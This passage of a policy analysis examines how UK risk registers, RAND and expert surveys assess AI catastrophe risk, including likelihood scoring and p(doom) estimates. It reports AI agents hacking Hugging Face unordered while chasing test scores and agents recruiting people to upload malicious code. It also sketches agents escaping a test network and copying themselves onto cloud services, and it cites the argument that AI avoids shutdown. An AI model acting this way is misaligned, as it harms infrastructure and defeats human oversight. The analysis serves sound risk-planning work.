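| Likelihood score | Chance over the assessment period | Per year, attack (two years) | Per year, accident or natural hazard (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
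| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13% | Over 6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1–6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |

An attack is thus roughly two and a half times as likely per year as an accident in the same column of the matrix. The difference in time periods can also move a risk from one column to another. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3, and a 9.6% chance over five, which scores 4. An AI accident could therefore look more probable than an AI-assisted attack even if both were equally likely to black out a region next year.

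The assumption of a constant yearly chance suits river floods better than AI. Suppose officials give an AI accident a 10% chance over five years. Spread evenly, that is about 2.1% a year. If the risk instead doubles each year as systems become more capable and more widely used, the chance is about 0.3% in the first year and 5.3% in the fifth. Both patterns produce the same score, but the second leaves much less time to prepare before the danger is serious. The government uses two years for attacks because the threat changes quickly, and that reason applies equally well to AI accidents.

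Some events are also hard to assign to a time period. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim experienced an attack that nobody had ordered. An owner writing up a similar event would have to decide whether it was malicious before estimating its likelihood.

### Where the impact scale stops

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* scored events from 1 to 5 for deaths. An event that killed up to 8 people scored 1. The upper limits for the next three scores were 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before, and anything above 1,000 scored 5. The scale needed a top score, and an event that kills 1,000 people in the UK already needs the state's full attention.

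Most of the range that matters for catastrophic risk lies above 1,000 deaths, where every event gets the same top score of 5. The 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, scored the same as an event with 1,001. If the scale continued upwards, with each level starting at five times as many deaths as the one below, that pandemic would score 9 and the death of everyone in the UK would score 11. A bounded loss of control over an AI system that killed 2,000 people, a worldwide pandemic from an engineered virus and human extinction would all sit in the top row of the matrix.

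Planners can accept this, because the same hospitals and emergency services would respond to the first two and nobody would respond to the third. Ministers deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to see the estimated death toll beside the score, or they might treat two risks as equal when one is hundreds of times as deadly.

### The trouble with a single worst case

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the reasonable worst-case method in its first report, published in July 2024. Before 2020, officials had planned mainly for one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated more on coping with its effects, such as large numbers of deaths, than on preventing its spread. These plans were poorly suited to the coronavirus. The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also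 said assessments should cover prevention, combinations of risks, long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.

The Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view. *Building resilience*, its review of the method behind the register, lists considering a range of scenarios as a principle of good practice.

In its January 2025 response, the government accepted that planners need to consider more than one scenario, and the 2026 register reflects some of the inquiry's advice. It has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding, and eight of its 95 entries are linked scenarios. The pandemic entry allows for a pathogen not yet identified. A specialist panel considers how emergencies harm vulnerable people, and risk owners must show how long-term risks make sudden ones worse. But officials continue to score reasonable worst cases, so the inquiry's main criticism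 still applies.

If the register's entry on loss of control over AI began with agents already loose on the internet, officials might plan well for restoring hospitals' computers but have no plan for cutting the agents off from the machines they run on. This would repeat the mistake officials made with influenza, when they planned for the consequences and assumed the virus would spread.

Leaving out the extremes can hide most of the expected loss. Suppose experts think that a failure of AI agents has a 20% chance of costing £10 million, a 4% chance of costing £1 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing £1 trillion. A risk owner would probably write up the second case and exclude the third as highly unlikely. Multiplying each loss by its chance gives £2 million, £40 million and £1 billion, so the excluded case accounts for 96% of the expected loss. The figures are invented, and a thinner tail would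 give a different result, but nobody can rule out a thick tail for AI.

The government argues that planning for reasonable worst cases keeps preparations proportionate. A department that planned for every extreme would spend its money on events that will almost certainly never happen. This argument is persuasive for stockpiles and response teams, which cost more the larger the disaster they must handle, but much less so for prevention, because a single measure, such as better security for model weights, may reduce the chance of both small and enormous disasters.

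### AI as a chronic risk

Acute risks, which are sudden events like fires and terrorist attacks, go on the matrix. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). The analysis covers 26 long-term challenges. It does not score their likelihood or impact, because the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that such scoring works less well for systemic, lasting problems. For each risk, they reviewed the evidence, considered how the risk might develop and mapped its links to other risks.

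The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier systems. It covers biased outputs, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud, concentrated market power and a possible AI arms race. Its map links AI to seven other risks, of which two are acute, and both involve misuse. One is cyberattacks, which AI could make more sophisticated. The other is attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The entry mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it does not discuss loss of control, and its map does not link AI to an accidental blackout or a failure of the financial system.

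Practitioners are meant to combine these entries in workshops, where they choose several chronic risks, write short stories about how the risks might interact, and trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In one suggested story about AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, attackers use AI to design ransomware and firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves. This is a reasonable way to think about slow change, but it doesn't give emergency planners an estimate of how many hospitals might lose their computers on the same day.

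The analysis also predates the incidents of 2026. The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. If the next edition took that long, the official analysis of AI as a chronic risk would be four years old by then.

### How AI reaches the matrix

AI also affects the register indirectly. At every update, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. The guide gives cyberattacks as an example of such an event. The Cabinet Office mentioned AI's rapid spread when it announced new entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

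This arrangement brings AI to the attention of the people who run existing plans. An energy official can ask whether AI makes an attack on the grid more likely without needing a separate theory of AI. But the matrix is a coarse way to record the answer. The top of each middle band is five times the bottom, so a risk can grow almost fivefold without changing bands. If AI tripled the two-year chance of an attack on water systems from 6% to 18%, the entry would stay in the same square, and a minister comparing the old and new matrices would see no change.

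The guide lists no AI event among the register's most significant risks or its additions. The closest entry is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers. An AI system could cause a similar failure, but the entry is about dependence on technology in general. Readers cannot tell from the public documents what else the classified assessment contains, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the published version.

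In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. Jarvis did not say whether it would. He wrote that the science department had its own AI risk register, which covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society and included loss-of-control scenarios. His answer did not describe the scenarios, give any scores or name who was responsible for the risks, so neither Parliament nor a local emergency planner could judge from it what the department was preparing for.

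It is also less clear than before who keeps that list. By October, the AI minister was speaking for both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan, who now had a seat in cabinet, promised action against AI risks in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). A more senior minister may find it easier to get other departments to prepare, but a reorganisation can also leave nobody feeling responsible for a list like this.

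### The case for an acute entry

The government defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-limited event that requires a sudden emergency response. Some AI incidents meet that definition, and ministers have begun to plan for them as emergencies. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan described cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute in which agents did things their operators had not intended. Some tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

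A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to such incidents. It warned that a major one could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise. This warning is the best argument for an entry, because the register saves effort mainly by planning for consequences that many risks share. If AI incidents need a different kind of response, a plan written for an ordinary blackout or cyberattack will not be enough.

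An entry would give the risk a named owner. Parliament could not find one when it asked about loss of control in February. Experts outside government could challenge the scenario, and local planners could read it. A risk does not need a precedent to be included, since the register already covers a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Nor does it have to be well understood, since officials added digital resilience failure after one major outage.

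Concern at the top of government has also grown. MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, opened an AI threat centre in October and warned about AI and bioweapons (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). When MPs asked OpenAI about rogue AI, it replied, "I cannot assure the committee". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). These statements are better evidence of political priority than of how likely the danger is. Still, it is odd for a prime minister to warn of a danger that the public list of emergencies leaves to a chronic-risk analysis from the year before.

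### The case against

Opponents of a separate AI entry can also argue from the principle of common consequences, since a blackout does the same harm whatever caused it. If a criminal group used a stolen model to attack the grid, the event would already belong under cyberattacks, and an AI entry would count it twice. Two departments might then each write a plan that assumes the other will take charge.

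The harm so far has also been small. The incidents of 2026 would score at the bottom of the register's impact scale, if they scored at all. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures with thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. But his statement partly undermines this reassurance, because the organisations the agents affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards.

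Scoring is the hardest problem. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the possible harm ranges from an unwanted purchase to human extinction. A risk owner could defend almost any square on the matrix by choosing a different scenario. Once published, the score would look as reliable as the one for flooding, which is based on long records. A likelihood score of 1 might also lead departments to ignore the subject.

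This objection is strong against an entry called "loss of control" but much weaker against a narrower one. An owner could write a scenario in which AI agents escape from a developer's test network, copy themselves onto a widely used cloud service and disable systems at several hospitals and ports, and operators need a week to remove them. Experts could argue about each step. Officials already know how to estimate impact from the number of hospitals affected and the length of the disruption. A two-year period would suit the speed of change. Ministers would consider existential outcomes separately, because the matrix cannot represent them.

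Estimating the likelihood would still require better data. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs published in November 2026, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules. The government has said it will look at ways to identify and report near misses. Without such reports, an owner would have to estimate how often AI incidents happen from those that companies chose to disclose or volunteers happened to find.

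The narrower entry seems worth having. It would count some risks twice, but the register already does this by listing water failure and a cyberattack on water systems separately. The greater danger is that the new response programmes will develop without a public scenario that hospitals, ports and local planners can use to prepare.

### The American assessment

The United States assessed AI as a separate hazard in 2024, in a report RAND produced under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. RAND's researchers used existing studies to examine how likely each hazard was, what harm it could do, how the risk might change over the next decade, and how uncertain the evidence was.

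This method does not need a single scenario for each hazard. It also has no top score at 1,000 deaths, so it can separate a disaster that kills thousands from one that threatens civilisation. However, its six results are harder to compare. Geologists and astronomers can use evidence of past events to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt and large asteroids strike. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and RAND treated their likelihood as deeply uncertain.

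RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of the four hazards that human activity influences, one of which is AI. According to RAND, AI could amplify the others, for example by making a pandemic or nuclear war more likely. It could also do harm directly by destabilising governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and might leave humans without power over their own future. The first concern resembles the British view that AI makes acute risks worse. The second goes further than the Chronic Risks Analysis, which does not mention humans losing control.

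The assessment was a one-off study rather than a working register. It did not make departments responsible for particular risks or give local planners scenarios to prepare for. The Act also requires other steps, including a strategy for keeping civilians safe in a catastrophic incident and a national exercise to test it, but it does not require a new assessment for ten years. RAND's account of AI already predates the incidents of 2026.

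In March 2025, President Trump ordered a register closer to the British model. His executive order on state and local preparedness gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and guide federal budgets and private investment. That wording covers an AI-assisted cyberattack, but a grid failure caused by a faulty AI system is neither natural nor malign, so officials could leave accidents out unless they interpret the order broadly.

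## Stating how likely a catastrophe is

Before an AI catastrophe can go on a risk matrix, someone has to estimate its likelihood. Hydrologists can estimate the likelihood of a flood by counting how often a river has reached a given height, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count. The technology also changes between one estimate and the next, so a figure from 2022 applies to systems that few people still use. The outcome also depends on how people respond to the forecast. If a forecast of 20% prompts governments to fix the problem, no catastrophe follows and the forecast looks wrong, even if it was sound at the time.

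Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but you also don't know what is on the other three faces. Probability handles the roll well but the unseen faces badly, and most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance rather than randomness. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list all the harms that frontier AI might cause, which is like not knowing how many faces the die has.

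### Surveys of AI researchers

Most substitutes for a historical record are collections of opinions. In 2023 a survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At least half of the answers were 5% or less, but a minority of much higher ones pulled up the mean. An adviser can make the same answers look mild or alarming by quoting only the median or only the mean.

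The wording of the question also affects the estimates. A separate group of the survey's respondents estimated the probability of a narrower event, in which extinction or disempowerment happens because humans fail to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader event. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again, since the broader event includes the narrower one.

The answer also depends on who is asked. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience answered a similar question before the speakers began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most researchers. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had improved in the two years since the researchers answered.

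The newest survey is about policy. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A minister can't infer the probability of a catastrophe from that, because one researcher might want a slowdown at a 1% risk and another might accept a 10% risk.

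### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions, explain their reasoning and try to persuade each other. The best-known one on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions. Its organisers published the results in 2023. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was about 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

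Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 of the 172 questions, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen turned out to be more expensive than they expected, and there was less carbon capture.

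Someone can correctly predict fast progress and still be wrong about whether it is dangerous, so the experts are not necessarily right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between a person's short-term accuracy and their view of long-term risk. Pooling forecasts is worthwhile because the median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat a simple projection of existing trends.

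A smaller project in 2023 recruited people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI and had them examine why they disagreed. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. They were much closer, at 30% and 40%, on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon severe harm could come, which a briefing would not show if it left out the time period.

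### Expert panels

The Delphi method is a more structured way to ask experts. They answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

In a RAND study, Romanosky and colleagues used this method to ask 24 experts about measures against catastrophic harm from AI. They did not ask how likely a catastrophe was, so the study is easy to misuse as evidence of that. The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, which is useful for estimating how governments will respond. But the panel was small and based entirely in the United States, so its views are weak evidence about other countries.

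The newest figures come from a much larger panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

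| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall from the second column to the third shows how much these experts think the outcome depends on the response. But each expert had to imagine what pragmatic safeguards would include, so the figures don't show which policies would produce that fall.

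The figures are also easy to misread. Saeri and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold even if they killed no one. A minister who hears "a 21% chance of catastrophe" may therefore wrongly picture a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

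The risks also can't simply be added together, because the combined chance depends on how they are linked. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the same event would set off all 18, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be linked, but did not ask about the combined chance.

The panel probably over-represents worried experts, because some volunteered and only a fifth of the 826 invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they specialised in, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. The experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The last round ended before the incidents of 2026, which could have raised or lowered the estimates.

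### Individual estimates, and refusing to give one

In the press and at hearings, officials mostly hear one person's estimate, known in the field as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects second-hand examples ranging from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20%. "Doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or any existential catastrophe, so some of these people are estimating different things.

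The time period of an estimate can also change when others repeat it. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The researcher meant within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the remark correctly but then restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same chance over four years is 2.6% a year.

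Shendruk's main objection is that no data support such probabilities. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes them more exactly, as measures of how confident a person is. But an audience that hears "50/50" on television assumes that somebody has measured something. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* contrasts them with the chance that a bridge will collapse. Engineers can narrow their disagreements about a bridge by comparing it with thousands of others, but people who disagree about AI have no such record to use.

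Some experts refuse to give a number. In reply, an article in Lawfare proposes estimating the parts of an extinction scenario separately, such as whether anyone will build AI that surpasses humans and whether its developers will fail to align it, and multiplying the results. This shows a listener where two advisers differ, but the answer is still unstable. Three steps at 20% each give 0.8%, and three at 80% give 51%, so a fourfold difference at each step becomes a 64-fold difference in the result. If experts give no number, an official who has to set a budget will supply one anyway, and it may well be zero.

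Lohn suggests a way between the two. Officials should keep asking for a probability, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance. For the die, the evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6 and ignorance is 3/6. A star is plausible to the extent that nothing rules it out, which is 4/6. To get a single probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by all the evidence:

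Probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against).

That gives 1/3 for the star. The same formula shows how the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group could arise even if both saw equally little evidence for catastrophe. If both groups put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 and the sceptics put the evidence against it at 0.4995, the sceptics' probability is 0.1%. If the concerned group puts the evidence against at only 0.0015 and regards nearly everything else as unknown, its probability is 25%. The two groups would then disagree about how much evidence there is that we are safe. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody asked the two groups Lohn's questions.

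The method has its own weakness when an analyst combines advisers' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined evidence for catastrophe is 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, it falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges that the answers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. The two extra questions are worth asking even without the arithmetic, because the answers show whether a low estimate comes from good evidence of safety or from a lack of information.

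### What "likely" means

Many advisers describe risk in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One minister could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%.

People can understand the same phrase about likelihood to mean very different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The US intelligence community now defines its terms for likelihood as numerical ranges, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel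 on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, or exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Definitions of likelihood terms differ. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst and "unlikely" to a climate scientist, and it would count as "High" under the guide to the British register.

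Readers also ignore definitions of probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probability sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. In their 2009 study, readers took "very likely" to mean something well below 90%, even when they could look up the official scale. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (more than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

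In AI briefings the error would mostly lead readers to overestimate the risk, because the catastrophes that officials discuss usually sit at the low end of the scale. A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean about 20% when the writer meant 5%. Writers can easily address this by putting the range beside the term every time, with the event and the period. Both bodies also state separately how confident they are in a judgement. An AI briefing could do the same, for example with "very unlikely (5–20% by 2030), low confidence", followed by the reason for the low confidence. An adviser who can't defend any range should say so plainly, because a term from an official scale would wrongly imply that someone had calculated the probability.

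### Three views of one cyberattack

Advisers may give different probabilities because they disagree about what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views in its booklet and applies each to a cyberattack that AI has made faster and cheaper. People who think AI is mostly hype consider the danger overrated. Those who see it as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, expect to manage the danger as defences spread over the next couple of decades. Those who think AI is on a path to superintelligence fear that systems could soon carry out sophisticated attacks beyond human control.

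The booklet gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented to show how the views could differ. In the example, a criminal group tries within the next two years to use AI to black out a region for a week. To succeed, AI has to get the attackers into the power system, the defenders have to fail to stop them in time, and the blackout has to last the full week.

| View | AI gets attackers in | Defenders fail | Blackout lasts a week | Overall chance |
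|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Normal technology | 80% | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Path to superintelligence | 95% | 70% | 30% | 20% |

The highest overall figure is 40 times the lowest, and the three would score 2, 3 and 4 on the British register.

The best argument for the **hype** view is that people mistake an impressive demonstration for a dependable tool. A model may solve a hard programming problem once and fail on a similar one the next time. Companies and investors profit from exaggeration, and AI has been through several booms that ended in disappointment and lost funding. Some evidence from 2026 supports this view, such as Astra's failures against fully protected targets. But other evidence from that year counts against the claim that the systems are fundamentally limited. Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system, and in September OpenAI published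 an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The 10% in the first column is now very hard to defend. The Federation of American Scientists itself largely sets this view aside when it examines global risks in its longer report.

The **normal technology** view holds that AI will spread only as fast as institutions adapt, which leaves time for people to build defences. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after factory owners had reorganised their plants around it. The best support from 2026 is that ordinary measures worked when someone applied them. OpenAI's models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure with the safeguards of its public product in place. The view's weak point is its assumption about time, because criminals can use a tool that fails too often for a hospital. If an attack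 works only 2% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success, though so many attempts would also be easier to notice. Unreliability therefore slows useful adoption more than it slows attacks, and two decades is far longer than the months by which freely available models trail the best ones.

Some people argue that AI is on a path to superintelligence. They say that AI is taking over AI research, so progress will accelerate, and that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support because nobody ordered it, but the support is limited because the agents were pursuing test scores and relied on OpenAI's machines.

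Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a sceptic's case while acknowledging AI's achievements. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests new algorithms, can already improve parts of their own machinery, but people set the goals and none of these systems sustains its own improvement. Klainerman compares this with chemists who can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. The comparison is imperfect, because AI developers start with a research process that already works and can automate it piece by piece, but it is still a fair reason to doubt that runaway progress is close. It offers less reassurance about the blackout, which would not require superintelligence.

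The evidence from 2026 counts heavily against the hype view, but it does not settle the dispute between people who think AI is a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence. They disagree about pace and whether an AI system can be an actor in its own right. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether it will arrive in time to matter. The first group might name agents that keep themselves running for weeks on machines their developer does not control. The second might name a year in which AI did most of the research but progress did not speed up.

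### Acting without an agreed number

Specialists use the term "deep uncertainty" when the people involved in a decision cannot agree on how the world works or how likely each outcome is. Waiting for agreement has its own risks. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but the harm may be difficult to reverse if they wait. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary cited by the Federation of American Scientists, advises officials to state their predictions openly and to prepare for them to fail.

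Often a minister needs to know only whether the probability is above a certain level. A measure pays for itself on average if the chance of the event is higher than

cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented).

Suppose a week-long blackout would cost £10 billion. Spare equipment costing £50 million would halve the loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of a blackout is above 1%. On the invented figures, believers in normal technology and in superintelligence would buy it, and believers in hype would not. A £2 million plan for running the grid by hand would prevent a tenth of the loss, so it is worth funding if the chance is above 0.2%, and all three groups would fund it. The Federation of American Scientists lists other measures that people with different views could support, including better testing, more openness from developers and government staff who can check companies' claims.

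The main objection is that this arithmetic becomes unreliable when the stakes are enormous. If the loss is the death of eight billion people, a measure that lowers the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and almost any sacrifice looks acceptable. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises a reward so vast that the victim hands over money on the tiny chance that the promise is true. The same reasoning can justify both banning advanced AI, because it might kill everyone, and rushing to build it, because it might prevent a pandemic that kills everyone. Measuring plausibility makes the problem worse, because the less anyone knows, the more plausible a catastrophe looks. Lohn notes that this could push governments towards more aggressive action.

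People who want strong measures reply that the estimates are far above one in a million. The median researcher in 2023 said 5%, and Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is a good argument against ignoring the subject, but it does not justify any particular policy, because the surveys measure belief in the danger and provide little evidence about whether a given policy would reduce it.

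Ministers can therefore ask for evidence about a proposed measure as well as the threat: how the measure would work, what would be lost if the danger turned out to be small, whether a later government could undo it, and whether it would make another risk worse. Better security for model weights does well on all of these tests, since it also stops ordinary thieves. A permanent ban on advanced AI, or a race to build it before anyone else, would need far stronger evidence, however many lives its supporters say are at stake.

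## Written assessments for ministers and legislators

Few ministers have time to read the studies behind an estimate or a proposal. Ministers usually read a few pages that an official has condensed from a longer summary, and at each stage somebody decides which findings and caveats to keep. The International AI Safety Report is a good case to study because anyone can compare its full text with its summaries and some of the company documents it draws on.

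### Who writes the International Report

The UK government commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on PR Newswire, credits more than 100 independent experts as the report's authors, but many of them only advised on it or reviewed it. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people wrote the text. They sent early drafts to specialists, then a combined draft to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate, and Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the report.

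Bengio and colleagues state that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of the panel. China is among them, but the United States is not. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version, for reasons that are unclear. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, 33 countries and organisations nominated members for the previous edition, one more than in 2026.

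The panel gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Nominating a panel member therefore did not amount to endorsing the findings, and an adviser who tells legislators that 30 countries agree with a particular finding is exaggerating. The American absence hardly affects the science, since researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley helped to write the report, but it makes the report easier for American officials to ignore.

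Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in the report. This lets governments as far apart as China's and the UK's work from one description of the evidence, but ministers have to find advice elsewhere. Some readers find advice in the report anyway. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, wrote that it "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. Bengio and colleagues had written only that layering "offers more robust risk management", though a reader could easily take that as advice. They also made a judgement about which subjects to cover. In 2026 they concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered.

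The report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the Hugging Face attack. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had started publishing interim updates. The second came out in November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). In July 2026, a UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its own assessment, the *Preliminary Report*. According to Brookings, it informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN invited all 193 member states. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited both the UN assessment and the February edition of the International Report.

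### One statement, from the test to the headline

The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 221 pages. It includes a three-page executive summary, a single page listing the main developments since 2025, and a box of key points at the start of each section. The report covers biological and chemical weapons in seven pages, the executive summary in three sentences, and the page of developments in two. The full section and all the shorter versions include the statement that developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

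Bengio and colleagues describe decisions of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's decision was about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 after a trial on planning a biological attack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

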